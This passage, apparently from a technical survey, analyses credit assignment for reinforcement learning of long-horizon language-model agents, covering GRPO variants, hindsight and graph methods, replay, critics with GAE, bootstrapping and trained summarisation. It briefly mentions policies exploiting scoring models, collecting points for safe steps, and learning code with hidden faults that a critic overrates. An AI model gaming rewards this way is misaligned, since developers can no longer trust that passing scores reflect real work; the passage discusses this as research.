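with probability 1 − δ. R is the set of candidate reward functions, |R| is its size, and the true function must be among them. C, the coverage, is the largest factor by which the new policy favours any action in any state compared with the policy that collected the data. The episodes must be independent samples from that older policy.

For a fixed error, the number of episodes in this guarantee grows with H³. Episodes a hundred times longer could need up to a million times as many, although this is an upper limit and the true requirement may be much lower. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcome rewards is no harder than learning from step rewards "up to polynomial factors in horizon". This rules out an exponential gap between the two when coverage is good. It is also consistent with the noise argument, in which the number of episodes grows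 only in proportion to length.

Coverage is the condition that language models are most likely to violate. Suppose the old policy flips a coin between two actions at each of 500 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. If the state contains only the step number, C is 2. If it contains the whole history, the last state the new policy reaches had probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ under the old policy, and C is 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Jia and colleagues, discussing a method for learning from preferences, acknowledge that when a model appends each token to its context, coverage of states essentially becomes coverage of entire episodes.

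Online training avoids the dependence on one fixed dataset because the model keeps collecting new episodes. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* that an efficient algorithm can learn from a single binary label per episode, and that its average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero as it collects more episodes. They assumed a parametric model of the labels, in which a set of unknown numbers determines the probability of a good label for any episode.

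*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the reward has a particular form and obtains a bound that again grows with H³. The bound requires function classes that contain the correct values and rewards, a further condition on how these functions carry over from one step to the next, and a limit on how much the states visited can vary between policies. This variation can be enormous when every history is a separate state, unless the set of candidate policies is small.

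Chen and colleagues also constructed a two-step problem in which learning from outcome rewards takes exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards as the number of parameters in the reward function grows. This holds even though the learner knows in advance how the states change. Learning from a final score can therefore be impractical even in a short episode if the score combines the effects of several actions in an uninformative way. It can still be manageable in a long episode if the score has a simple structure.

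None of these guarantees covers PPO or GRPO applied to a pretrained model. Pretraining probably helps a great deal, since the model starts with a small range of sensible actions and sometimes succeeds before any reinforcement learning. Hilton and colleagues, whose models were trained from scratch, also expected pretrained models to need fewer samples. Experiments are needed to measure how much this advantage offsets the growth in noise and the shortage of successes at a million tokens.

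## Dividing credit among turns and stages

One way to reduce the noise in a long episode is to give its parts separate advantages. Suppose a model has to repair a program that charges some customers twice. In the first 39 turns it reads code and logs, and narrows the fault to either the retry queue or the payment records. In turn 40 it wrongly settles on the queue. It spends the remaining 260 turns competently rewriting code unrelated to the fault, and the final tests fail.

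The training system runs 16 episodes of this task. For simplicity, all of them are identical up to turn 40. The model then chooses the payment records in four episodes, and three of those pass. It chooses the queue in the other twelve, and one of those passes because the model later discovers the mistake. With 4 successes in 16, GRPO gives each failed episode an advantage of −0.58, which applies equally to all 300 turns, including turn 40.

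### Tokens, turns, stages and episodes

The credit of an action is the expected final reward after it minus the expected final reward before it. Before turn 40 the expected reward is 4/16, or 0.25. After the wrong choice it is 1/12, or 0.08, and after the right one it is 3/4, or 0.75. The wrong choice gets a credit of −0.17 and the right one +0.50. The credits in a failed episode add up to −0.25, the difference between its reward of 0 and the initial expected reward. The wrong choice at turn 40 accounts for two-thirds of that, and the 260 later turns share the rest.

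| Level | What shares one credit value | Values in the example, at 500 tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One generated token | 150,000 |
| Turn | One complete response | 300 |
| Stage | A run of turns with one purpose, such as diagnosis, rewriting or testing | 3 |
| Episode | Everything the model generated | 1 |

When a model uses tools, the turn is a natural unit because the environment reacts only to a complete command. The harness can also inspect or save the state of the files between turns, which it can't usefully do in the middle of a command. Turn-PPO, which Zhang describes in a survey of 69 papers published up to July 2026, treats each response as one action. It reported better stability and results than ordinary PPO on two small benchmarks.

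Turns can be too fine a unit when an episode has many hundreds of them. Each turn needs its own estimate, and Zhang expects these estimates to require a lot of compute and become statistically unreliable. Stages need fewer estimates, but if a stage contains one bad decision and a hundred good ones, they all share the same credit, as they would in a whole episode, though fewer turns are affected.

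### Comparing actions taken from the same state

If several episodes pass through the same state and then act differently, their results can be compared from that point. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, built a method called GiGPO on this idea. It searches a group of finished episodes for identical environment states, such as the same web page or room, and collects the actions that the model took there. Each action's advantage is then

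A = A_episode + ω · A_state

where A_episode is the usual GRPO advantage. A_state compares the rewards that followed the actions taken from the same state, and ω sets its weight, which was 1 in the experiments. The method needs no extra episodes and no critic.

In the repair example, A_state adds another −0.58 to turn 40 of a failed episode, for a total of −1.15. Later turns whose states occur only once stay at −0.58, so the mistake now gets twice the penalty of each of those turns. But the episode that chose the payment records and failed for another reason also gets −1.15 for its correct choice, because GiGPO scores each action by the result of its own episode. *PGPO* (2026) identifies this dependence as a weakness, particularly for failed episodes.

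Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid that error by pooling all the episodes into a graph whose nodes are states. Each state gets an estimated probability of success, Φ, which is the average over the states that followed it, weighted by how often the model went to each. An action that leads from state s to state s′ earns

log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s)

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If each action has only one possible outcome, Φ(s′)/Φ(s) equals the probability of the action among successful episodes divided by its probability among all episodes. The right choice in turn 40 triples the probability of success, from 0.25 to 0.75, and the wrong choice divides it by three, so their credits are +1.10 and −1.10. The method then standardises the credits across the 16 actions and adds the episode advantage, which gives the correct choice in the unlucky episode +1.15 instead of −1.15.

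GraphGPO, an earlier graph method, scores a state by its shortest observed path to success. It would rate the wrong diagnosis as highly as the right one if the one episode that recovered from the wrong diagnosis took no more turns than the others. When Zhu and colleagues scored states by this best case instead of their average, success on household tasks fell from 95.7% to 90.1%.

The published settings would not work for a 300-turn repair. Zhu and colleagues multiply Φ by 0.95 for every step to penalize detours, and raise any value below 0.01 to 0.01 before taking the logarithm. Even when success is certain, the value drops below that floor if success is 90 steps away. At turn 40, with 260 turns to go, both choices would have the value 0.01, so the credit would be zero. A factor of 0.999 would leave 77% of the value after 260 turns, but the tests did not cover episodes this long.

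Both methods also need states that recur. Feng and colleagues found that more than 65% of states recurred in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, partly because untrained models walk in circles. Turn 40 of the repair example is a favourable case because the model has only read files, so the working folder is unchanged. After a few dozen edits, hardly any two episodes will have identical files. Even if the files are identical, the states may not be equivalent, because the model may have read different things in each episode. This mattered less in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, where the model kept only its two most recent steps in memory.

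GiGPO reduces to GRPO when no state recurs, and Feng and colleagues present GRPO's performance as a lower limit on GiGPO's. But GiGPO can do worse than GRPO if it groups states that are only similar. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran GiGPO on research questions with web search, grouping turns by the similarity of their observations. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, it scored 13.3%, compared with 34.3% for GRPO and 23.4% for the model before training. On BrowseComp-Plus, where a model answers difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, GiGPO beat GRPO with a 32-billion-parameter model but fell slightly behind it with an 8-billion-parameter model.

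### Judging actions once the result is known

People who know how a task ended can often tell which decisions led to the outcome. HCAPO, the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses the model itself to do this. After an episode, it adds the successful final state to the model's input and recomputes the probability of each recorded action. It divides this probability by the episode's average, limits the ratio to a fixed range, and multiplies the reward by it, so actions that look likely given the success get more credit. This takes about 8.3% of training time because the model only scores existing text.

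In the three episodes that chose the payment records and passed, HCAPO would probably raise the credit for turn 40, since checking the records looks obvious once the repair is known. A failed episode has a reward of 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by any ratio, so the method cannot single out the wrong diagnosis. It also leaves the mistake uncorrected in the episode that recovered, because Tan and colleagues discard negative hindsight scores in successful attempts. The model has to learn from good choices in successful episodes, and such episodes are rare on hard tasks.

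Zhang adds that knowing the outcome does not show whether a turn caused it or luck did. The scores reflect plausibility according to the model, and a model that is wrong about payment systems will score turn 40 wrongly even with the outcome available.

Yin and colleagues also ask the model which turns mattered, but check its answers against the other episodes in the group. When the model summarises its history, it lists the turns it found decisive. The method, Self-Credit, then looks for similar turns in other episodes and multiplies the advantage of a listed turn by a weight:

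- 2.5 in a successful episode, if at least two successful episodes and no failed ones list a similar turn;
- 1.5 in a failed episode, if at least two failed episodes and no successful ones do (this weight falls to 1 during training);
- 1 if both kinds of episode list it;
- 1.5 for other listed turns in successful episodes, and 1 in failed ones.

If several failed repairs list the choice of the retry queue, the penalty for turn 40 grows from −0.58 to −0.87. But if the one episode that recovered also lists that choice, the weight returns to 1, which removes the extra penalty. Recoveries may well be common in long episodes, so a single recovery could often cancel useful evidence from many failures.

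Self-Credit compares actions by what they found, so it does not need identical starting states. Two searches match if the documents they returned overlap by at least 60%. A repair task would need its own matching rule, perhaps based on which file the model opened or changed. The method assumes that each turn contributes to the result independently. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, since opening a document depends on the search that found it.

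In tests, removing the penalty for repeated failures lowered the larger model's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 47.0% to 34.9%, and the smaller model learned to search excessively without committing to an answer. Replacing the model's own lists with random turns reduced the larger model's accuracy to 38.6%.

### Milestones, plans and execution

Developers can also reward intermediate results directly, as in the method BEACON. For the repair, a test that reproduces the double charge might earn 0.2, making that test pass another 0.3, and passing all the tests the final 0.5. Suppose the agent reproduced the fault in turn 25 of the failed episode and reached no further milestone. If each turn's credit counts only rewards that arrive later, turns 1 to 25 get credit for the first milestone and turns 26 to 300 get none. This keeps some useful early work from being blamed for the failure, but still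 leaves 275 turns as possible causes.

A milestone for editing the correct file would narrow the search to turn 40 or 41, but someone would have to know the correct file in advance, and the milestone would penalise a valid repair made elsewhere. Many intermediate actions have no obvious test. Zhang describes a design by Wei and colleagues that uses automatic checks where they exist and a second language model to judge the remaining turns.

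Adding up step scores can also encourage a model to collect points for safe steps that don't advance the solution. PURE, a method for mathematics that Zhang reviews, values a state by the lowest score among its future steps instead of their sum, so many easy points can't make up for a serious error. In the repair, a low score for the diagnosis would then outweigh high scores for any number of tidy edits.

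HiPER takes another approach and assigns credit to the plan separately from its execution. In turn 40, the model plans to rewrite the retry queue. The plan fails, so the choice of plan gets negative credit. The later turns carry out the plan correctly, so they can get positive credit even though the tests fail.

The drawback of this separation is that a model rewarded for following plans has less incentive to question a bad one. In the example, one episode passed because the model abandoned its original diagnosis. The execution reward therefore has to allow the model to stop and replan, and the training system must determine when that was justified.

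Zhang considers hierarchies the most promising direction for very long episodes but finds that most current ones have only two levels, which is too few. ArCHer, an early example, used a critic to rate whole turns and a separate update for the tokens within them. PilotRL trains in three phases, first on plans, then on steps, then on tokens.

### Replaying from a saved state

All these methods use existing episodes to infer what would have happened after a different choice. A replay can measure this by running each choice from the same point. The harness saves the files, running processes and context before turn 40, then continues several times with the retry queue and several times with the payment records. Because everything before the choice is the same, the difference in average reward estimates the effect of the choice. Zhang shows that this estimate is unbiased if both branches start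 from the same state and continue under the same conditions, including the same model and tests.

With the success rates in the example, the true difference is 0.67. Running eight continuations for each choice would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.18, which is accurate enough to identify the mistake. If every continuation runs to turn 300, they take 4,160 turns in total, about the same as 14 complete episodes. Testing one alternative at each of the 300 turns in the same way would take about as many turns as 2,400 complete episodes.

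Replay is therefore practical only for a few selected turns. The model's uncertainty can help select them and takes little compute to measure. In turn 40 it chose the queue about three times in four, whereas in many other turns it is almost certain to run the obvious next command. Zhang reports that CARL, a method that selects uncertain actions, matched its own baseline with 72% fewer gradient updates, though it did not save episodes. Selecting turns by uncertainty also misses mistakes that the model makes confidently. If the model had chosen the queue in every episode, neither its uncertainty nor a comparison within the group would have pointed to turn 40.

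Restoring the state exactly is also difficult. A web service may have changed, a database may contain new entries, and feeding the same text back into a model does not always reproduce its internal state. Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much the results vary when nothing is deliberately changed. Judging an action from a written record, without a replay, can be even less reliable. Zhang constructs a case in which the same text, actions and rewards could come from either of two worlds, one where an action helped and one where it did harm.

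### Results and episode lengths

| Method | Benchmark and model size | GRPO | New method | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO (Feng and colleagues) | ALFWorld, 7 billion weights | 77.6% | 90.8% | Up to 50 steps, over 20,000 tokens |
| HCAPO (Tan and colleagues) | WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1% | 73.8% | About 6 to 8 steps |
| GraphHCA (Zhu and colleagues) | ALFWorld, 7 billion | 73.4% | 96.9% | Up to 50 steps |
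| Self-Credit (Yin and colleagues) | BrowseComp-Plus, 32 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% | 39 turns on average, at most 100 |

WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the model must find and buy a suitable product. All the results are averages over three training runs.

Every method beat GRPO in its own study, often by a wide margin, but the baseline scores vary between studies. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO figure of 66.1% on WebShop from Feng and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues report 75.4% for GRPO with the same model, which is higher than HCAPO's 73.8%. Because the two GRPO figures differ by nine points, GraphHCA's three-point lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld is hard to interpret.

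Self-Credit differs from its GRPO baseline in both summarisation and credit assignment, since the baseline could not summarise a long history. SUPO, a baseline that summarises but gives uniform credit, reached 36.9%, so the gain from better credit is probably nearer to 10 points than 14. The test set has only 83 questions, so the lead of 5.6 points over the best competing method amounts to fewer than five questions.

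A million tokens is about 50 times the length of a long ALFWorld episode. Self-Credit comes closest to that length, with episodes that could reach roughly 180,000 tokens because it allows up to ten summaries, each triggered at about 16,000 tokens of context. Most of its episodes were probably much shorter. These experiments are good evidence that finer credit helps small models over dozens of turns when a reasonable share of attempts succeed. They do not test whether states still recur, or whether a model can still identify its decisive turns, after hundreds of turns of programming.

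### The precedent from mathematics

The main objection to all this work is that, as Lambert noted, simple outcome rewards did better than step scores in mathematics and code. Training on more episodes with crude credit might again work better than training on fewer episodes with precise credit.

The precedent applies most directly to methods with a separate scoring model, which can be wrong and which the policy can learn to exploit. GiGPO, GraphHCA and replay avoid that problem because they take their credit from final results. Finer credit did have some success in mathematics. Zhang lists VinePPO, which continues a solution several times from intermediate points and improved on PPO, and SPRO, which reportedly had 3.4 times the training efficiency of GRPO.

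Longer episodes strengthen the case for dividing credit more finely. Zhang discusses RAGEN, a study of agents which found that training with episode-level credit led models to repeat the same safe actions. Zhang treats this as evidence of one way training can fail, not as a general law. Wang and colleagues still compare whole episodes in their repository-building runs.

Tool use separates an episode into distinct actions and creates states that a harness can save, but it also makes individual steps harder to judge. A reader can check a line of algebra immediately, while the value of a search or a diagnosis may become clear only a hundred turns later. Step scores from a judge could therefore be less reliable for agents than they were for mathematics, even as the need for them grows.

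Zhang conjectures that computation is better used to run more episodes for short reasoning tasks and to improve credit assignment for long agentic tasks, but found no paper that systematically determines which use is better. For the repair task, a fair test would compare 14 additional complete episodes with 16 replays of turn 40, which take about the same number of turns. It would also count the computation needed to identify turn 40 as the one to replay.

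## Value functions and learning before an episode ends

Replaying every turn of a long episode takes too much compute, but a critic can estimate the episode's eventual reward at each turn without replays. With a pass/fail reward, it predicts the chance that the episode will succeed. Developers train the critic on many contexts recorded from earlier episodes, adjusting it until its predictions come close to the rewards those episodes earned. They can then also use its predictions for unfinished episodes.

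### One bad turn

The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the change in the critic's prediction over one step, plus any reward that arrives in that step:

δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) is the prediction before step t and V(sₜ₊₁) is the prediction after it. rₜ is the reward at that step. If there is only an outcome reward, rₜ is zero except at the last step. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but for now γ is 1. If the critic is accurate, an action's average TD error equals its advantage.

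Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the TD errors from the current step to the end, with weights that shrink at each step:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the repair takes only five turns, each counting as one step, and the predicted chance of success falls from 0.70 to 0.20 when the model rewrites the wrong part of the program.

| Turn | Prediction before and after | Advantage at λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
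|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the logs | 0.50, 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.01 | −0.50 |
| 2. Reproduces the fault | 0.60, 0.70 | +0.10 | −0.18 | −0.60 |
| 3. Rewrites the wrong part | 0.70, 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.55 | −0.70 |
| 4. Tidies the new code | 0.20, 0.20 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| 5. Submits, and the tests fail | 0.20, reward 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

At λ = 0, the advantage is just the TD error, and turn 3 gets most of the negative advantage. This depends entirely on the critic. If it had still predicted 0.70 after turns 3 and 4, turn 3 would have an advantage of 0 and the harmless last turn would have −0.70. At λ = 1, all the later predictions cancel, so the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before the turn, and errors in later predictions don't affect it. But turn 2 gets −0.60 for useful work because of a mistake that came after it. Intermediate values of λ reduce this noise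 but let in some of the critic's errors.

### Constants that suit short episodes

A discount of 0.9999 per token leaves 37% of the reward after 10,000 tokens, 0.005% after 100,000, and a fraction of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ after a million. With this discount, even a perfect critic would predict practically zero at the start of every million-token episode, whether the attempt was going well or badly, so the first turns would have no learning signal. A discount of 0.999999 leaves 37% after a million tokens, but the same 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ after 100 million.

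Developers can avoid this by discounting per turn or by not discounting at all. A discount factor of 0.9999 per turn still leaves 94% of the reward after 636 turns. Li and colleagues used no discount (γ = 1) when they trained their coding agents. With a single reward at the end, the main effect of a discount is to favour shorter attempts, which may not be what the developer wants.

The weights in GAE are powers of γλ, so they can vanish even without a discount (γ = 1). At the common setting of λ = 0.95, the TD error that contains the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier. Unlike γ, λ leaves the value of a late reward unchanged and only limits how far back the advantage uses that reward directly. For earlier tokens, the advantage depends mostly on the critic's predictions, so a small λ does serious damage only if the critic is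 inaccurate.

### Critics on long mathematical answers

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) investigated why PPO failed on mathematics problems that need long reasoning. During ordinary PPO training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers soon became much shorter, and its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) reached only 5.6%.

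Yuan and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the critic was initialized. Developers often start from a reward model, which is trained to score finished answers and tends to give incomplete ones low scores. As a critic, it predicts higher values as the answer gets longer, so most TD errors are positive even when the model being trained has done nothing particularly good. GAE adds up these errors, which inflates the advantages of the earliest tokens the most. They concluded that this bias towards early tokens caused the answers to get shorter.

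The critic's training targets also used λ = 0.95. Far from the end of an answer, those targets consisted almost entirely of the critic's own predictions and contained hardly any of the actual reward.

VC-PPO makes two changes to PPO. Before the policy starts to learn, it trains the critic on answers from a fixed policy, using the actual final rewards. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. With a context of 8,000 tokens, these changes raised the score to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO.

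With the critic's λ fixed at 1, the policy did best with a λ slightly below 1. It scored 34.3% at a λ of 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noisy targets harm a critic, which learns by ordinary regression, less than noisy advantages harm the policy gradient. The score also depended on how long the critic was initially trained. After 100 steps of policy training, it was 20.6% with 50 steps of initial critic training, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop at 150 steps to possible overfitting.

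Yuan and colleagues also argue that any critic can be used this way without biasing the policy gradient. This is true of the prediction subtracted as a baseline, because it does not depend on the action. But when λ is below 1, later predictions also replace part of the reward, and errors in them bias the update.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both changes and made λ depend on the length l of the answer:

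λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

The weights in GAE then add up to about αl, so the number of later tokens that substantially affect each advantage estimate grows in proportion to the answer's length. With α = 0.05, as in *VAPO*, λ is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The same formula would give 0.99998 for a million tokens.

The complete method scored 60% on the 2024 AIME problems. It scored 45% without the length-adaptive λ, 33% without separate values of λ for the critic and policy, and 11% without initial critic training. Removing any one of four other changes lowered the score by less. The seven losses add up to 123 points, but the gain over ordinary PPO was 55, so the changes depend on one another and no single loss measures what a change would achieve alone.

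The formula keeps the final reward's influence on the first token constant at any length, and α sets the size of that influence. At α = 0.05, the weight is about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, so the start of the answer still depends on the critic. Li and colleagues used α = 1.5, which gives a weight of 51% before their separate correction for compactions, so their agents relied much more on actual results. They also trained the critic for 50 steps first, then updated it twice for every policy update so that it could keep up with the changing policy.

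These experiments are good evidence that PPO failed on long answers in earlier work because of poor critic training rather than a basic limit on critics. They are weaker evidence about million-token episodes, because a critic for mathematics reads one continuous argument, while a critic for a coding agent must judge how an unfinished program will behave, often from a summary of earlier work.

### Learning from an unfinished episode

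Bootstrapping replaces rewards that have not yet arrived with the critic's prediction. The training program cuts the episode, uses the prediction at the cut as the value of everything after it, and applies GAE to the part before the cut. If it cuts the five-turn repair after turn 3, it has the TD errors +0.10, +0.10 and −0.50. The policy can then learn from the bad third turn before the model has written the rest of the code.

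In their talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Taylor and Taylor (2026) described their London company General Reasoning's approach to training on much longer tasks. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Agent Tasks* (2026) summarises their case for bootstrapping. In General Reasoning's experience, training can tolerate a policy lag of up to eight updates. If updates continued during episodes that last weeks, the lag would exceed that limit, so the processors would have to stand idle until the episodes end. With a critic, the system can update on the parts of the episodes it already has.

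A system that makes one update an hour would make 336 during a two-week episode, far more than eight. Waiting for every episode to finish would avoid the lag but make learning much slower. *VAPO* took about 5,000 updates, and its batch sizes suggest 16 updates per round of sampling, or roughly 310 rounds. At two weeks per round, that would take 12 years. If developers train only on complete tasks of that length, the case for bootstrapping is strong, but they could also train on shorter tasks or find rewards that arrive earlier.

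The drawback is bias from a wrong critic, as Taylor and Taylor acknowledge in ZenML's account. Suppose the critic's prediction stays at 0.70 after the mistake in turn 3. The three turns before the cut then have TD errors of +0.10, +0.10 and 0, which add up to +0.20, whereas an accurate critic would give −0.30. More episodes reduce random noise but do not remove an error the critic makes every time. The policy could learn to produce work that the critic overrates, such as tidy code with a hidden fault.

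New information about results also reaches early predictions slowly. If the system cuts a million-token episode into 20 parts and trains the critic on each part as it arrives, only the last part has an actual reward as its target. The target for each earlier part is the critic's prediction at the start of the next part. It could take about 20 rounds of training on similar tasks before the result affects predictions at the beginning. Training on complete episodes with λ = 1 avoids this delay but requires waiting for each episode to end.

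Developers can't both rely mainly on actual results and learn long before those results arrive, and the length-adaptive λ makes this conflict worse. At a million tokens, α = 0.05 spreads the weights over about 50,000 tokens and α = 1.5 over 1.5 million. A cut after 10,000 tokens would remove most of the later TD errors that these settings are meant to include and use the critic's prediction instead.

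Running several continuations from the cut can show how large the bias is. With 16 continuations, the success rate for one state has a standard error of at most 0.125. That is precise enough to detect a large error in the critic's prediction, and averaging over many states would reveal smaller systematic errors. Zhang classes critics as predictive proxies unless developers calibrate them against real continuations or interventions. If a task lasts weeks, running the continuations also takes weeks.

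ZenML notes that the talk gave no detailed experimental comparisons. Li and colleagues trained a critic for coding agents, but only on complete episodes of at most about 320,000 tokens. Bootstrapping from unfinished episodes of 10 million to 100 million tokens is therefore an extrapolation.

### OpenAI Five

The closest precedent is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2, a computer game between two teams of five, in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes games of about 45 minutes in which the system chose an action 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times per game. That is far fewer steps than a million tokens, but many more than the few hundred turns of a long coding episode.

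Early in the project, the machines finished a whole game before sending the data to the trainer. By then the weights had changed thousands of times, and the resulting gradients were "often useless or destructive". The final system sent data every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, and used the critic's predictions for the rest of the game. Because λ was 0.95, GAE gave most of its weight to about the next 20 steps, so stopping after 256 steps had little effect on most of its estimates.

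Berner and colleagues expressed the discount as a horizon, the length of one step (0.133 seconds) divided by 1 − γ. They lengthened the horizon during training. The shares in the last column follow from the formula.

| Horizon | γ per step | Where they used it | Final reward left after 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.9978 | Start of OpenAI Five | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 3 minutes | 0.9993 | Start of a second training run, Rerun | 0.00004% |
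| 6 minutes | 0.9996 | Later in Rerun | 0.06% |
| 14 minutes | 0.99984 | End of OpenAI Five | 4% |
| 1 hour | 0.99996 | Experiment with a reward only for winning or losing | 48% |

In a separate experiment with OpenAI Five, researchers took a skilled agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with different horizons. Longer horizons made it win more often against its earlier version, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. Twelve minutes is about 5,400 steps. The result supports gradually lengthening the horizon of an agent that is already competent. It is weak evidence about training from scratch, and some of the benefit may have come from intermediate rewards a few minutes away rather than from the final win. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports that the system learned hour-long games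 although each gradient calculation went back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds.

Bootstrapped predictions also fell after setbacks during a game. Berner and colleagues trained an extra output to predict the chance of winning. Its target was its own prediction at the end of each 30-second piece, unless the game had ended. In the first game against the champions, the prediction dropped after about 5 minutes, when the system unexpectedly lost several of its characters. It rose to 95% at about 18 minutes, after the system had killed three opposing characters in a row.

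Language agents lack several of the conditions behind this success. The first is the ability to simulate many episodes quickly. OpenAI ran games on 80,000 to 172,800 processor cores, and every two seconds the trainer received about 2 million frames, equivalent to some 25 complete games. Berner and colleagues could therefore keep correcting the critic with new results. In the repository-building runs, by contrast, a single update needed 512 episodes that each took hours.

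The rewards were also much denser. The agent received 5 points for winning, lost a point when one of its characters died, gained several for destroying a tower and earned small amounts for collecting gold. The team chose these rewards using its knowledge of the game. With frequent rewards, λ = 0.95 can work even in a long game, because useful information often arrives within the next few seconds. The same λ contributed to the collapse of PPO on long mathematical answers, which have a single reward at the end.

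In a small experiment, an agent trained without the intermediate rewards still consistently beat a hand-written program. It needed far more data than the agent trained with them, but the result shows that a critic can learn from wins and losses alone over 20,000 steps when games take little compute to run.

Finally, every match followed the same rules on the same map, with characters from a pool of 17, so what the critic learned in one match applied to the next. A coding agent, by contrast, works on a different program in each task. Berner and colleagues expected their methods to extend to other two-team, zero-sum games that can run in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Few of the week-long tasks General Reasoning has in mind fit that description.

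## Training a model to summarise its own history

After a compaction, a model can use only the summary and a few recent turns. At first, developers treated summarising as a fixed procedure, applied when running a model that had already been trained. Since 2025, several groups have trained models to summarise as part of the episode, so that the final reward also changes how the model writes its summaries.

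### The four steps of a compaction

Li and colleagues compact the history of their coding agents as follows:

1. The harness tracks how much of the window is left. It starts a compaction when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, which is at about 70,000 tokens with a window of 80,000.
2. It appends a fixed request to the full history, and the model that is working on the task writes the summary. The request asks for the user's instructions, the files examined or changed, errors and how the model dealt with them, decisions, pending tasks and current work.
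3. The harness discards the history and builds a new context from the system instructions, the summary and the two most recent turns, copied word for word.
4. A short note tells the model to carry on without asking questions and to rely on the recent turns for the latest state of the work.

The next compaction summarises this new context, including the first summary. A detail from the start of a long episode therefore stays in context only if every summary includes it.

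Suppose the model that repairs the double charges finds in turn 30 that the live program reads its settings from /srv/billing/retry.conf, and that the copy in the repository has no effect. The window fills in turn 90, and the model writes a summary of the diagnosis and the finished edits but leaves out the path. In turn 210 it needs to change a retry limit, finds the copy in the repository and edits that. It submits its work in turn 300, and the final tests fail.

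The edit in turn 210 was reasonable given what the context contained. The error came from a few words missing from a summary written 120 turns earlier, which was perhaps 1,000 tokens out of 150,000. A critic that reads only the rebuilt context can't tell that a path is missing, so its prediction may not fall until the tests fail. The omission doesn't have to ruin the run, because the file is still on the disk and a careful model could find it again, though this would take extra turns. Information that existed only in the context, such as the reason for rejecting an approach, is harder to recover.

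To measure how much summaries matter, Li and colleagues had three models write them while the same small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, did the rest of the work. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5% with its own and 49.0% with those by Qwen3-30B-A3B. The difference between the best and worst results is 13 tasks, even though the agent's history was compacted only about once per attempt on average. Part of this difference may come from ideas the stronger summariser contributed rather than from better memory, because the summaries include diagnoses and next steps.

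### From reading documents to using tools

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to keep notes while reading. The model must answer a question about a document too long for its 8,000-token window. It reads 5,000 tokens at a time, and after each piece it writes a new memory of about 1,000 tokens, which replaces the old one. It then answers from the final memory alone. The reward is pass/fail, and a variant of GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every memory the model wrote.

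Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on documents of about 60,000 tokens, split into 12 pieces. It answered 81% of test questions correctly on documents of 7,000 tokens and 72% on documents of 3.5 million, which it read in about 700 pieces. A Qwen model of the same size with a nominal window of 1 million tokens fell from 62% to 0% at 896,000 tokens. If the trained model's whole decline came from forgetting, and the relevant facts were on average halfway through the document, each rewrite of its summary had about a 0.035% chance of losing them.

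Summarising is easier when a model is reading a text than when it is acting as an agent. In reading, the model has the question from the start, so it can pick out relevant facts, and its memory doesn't affect which text comes next. An agent that loses a fact may take different actions and then get different results.

Lu, Sun and colleagues, in *Beyond the Context Window*, applied the idea to agents with tools. Their method, SUPO, also dates from 2025. It treats the summary as one more response by the policy, and the policy gradient extends to it directly:

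Δθ ∝ A · Σₛ Σᵢ ∇ log π(aₛ,ᵢ | xₛ,ᵢ)

Here s runs over the segments of the episode, including the calls that write summaries, and i runs over the generated tokens in each segment. The context the model had when it generated token aₛ,ᵢ is xₛ,ᵢ. The harness rebuilds the context by a fixed rule, so the rebuilding, like the tool outputs, adds no term to the gradient. In *ContextPilot* (2026), which reproduced SUPO for comparison, the harness requests a summary at 28,500 tokens, 95% of its input limit.

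SUPO gives every turn the same credit, so it would penalise the summary in turn 90 no more than any other turn. *ReSum* (2025), a related method for search agents, trains on the segments but, according to Li and colleagues, does not train the summariser.

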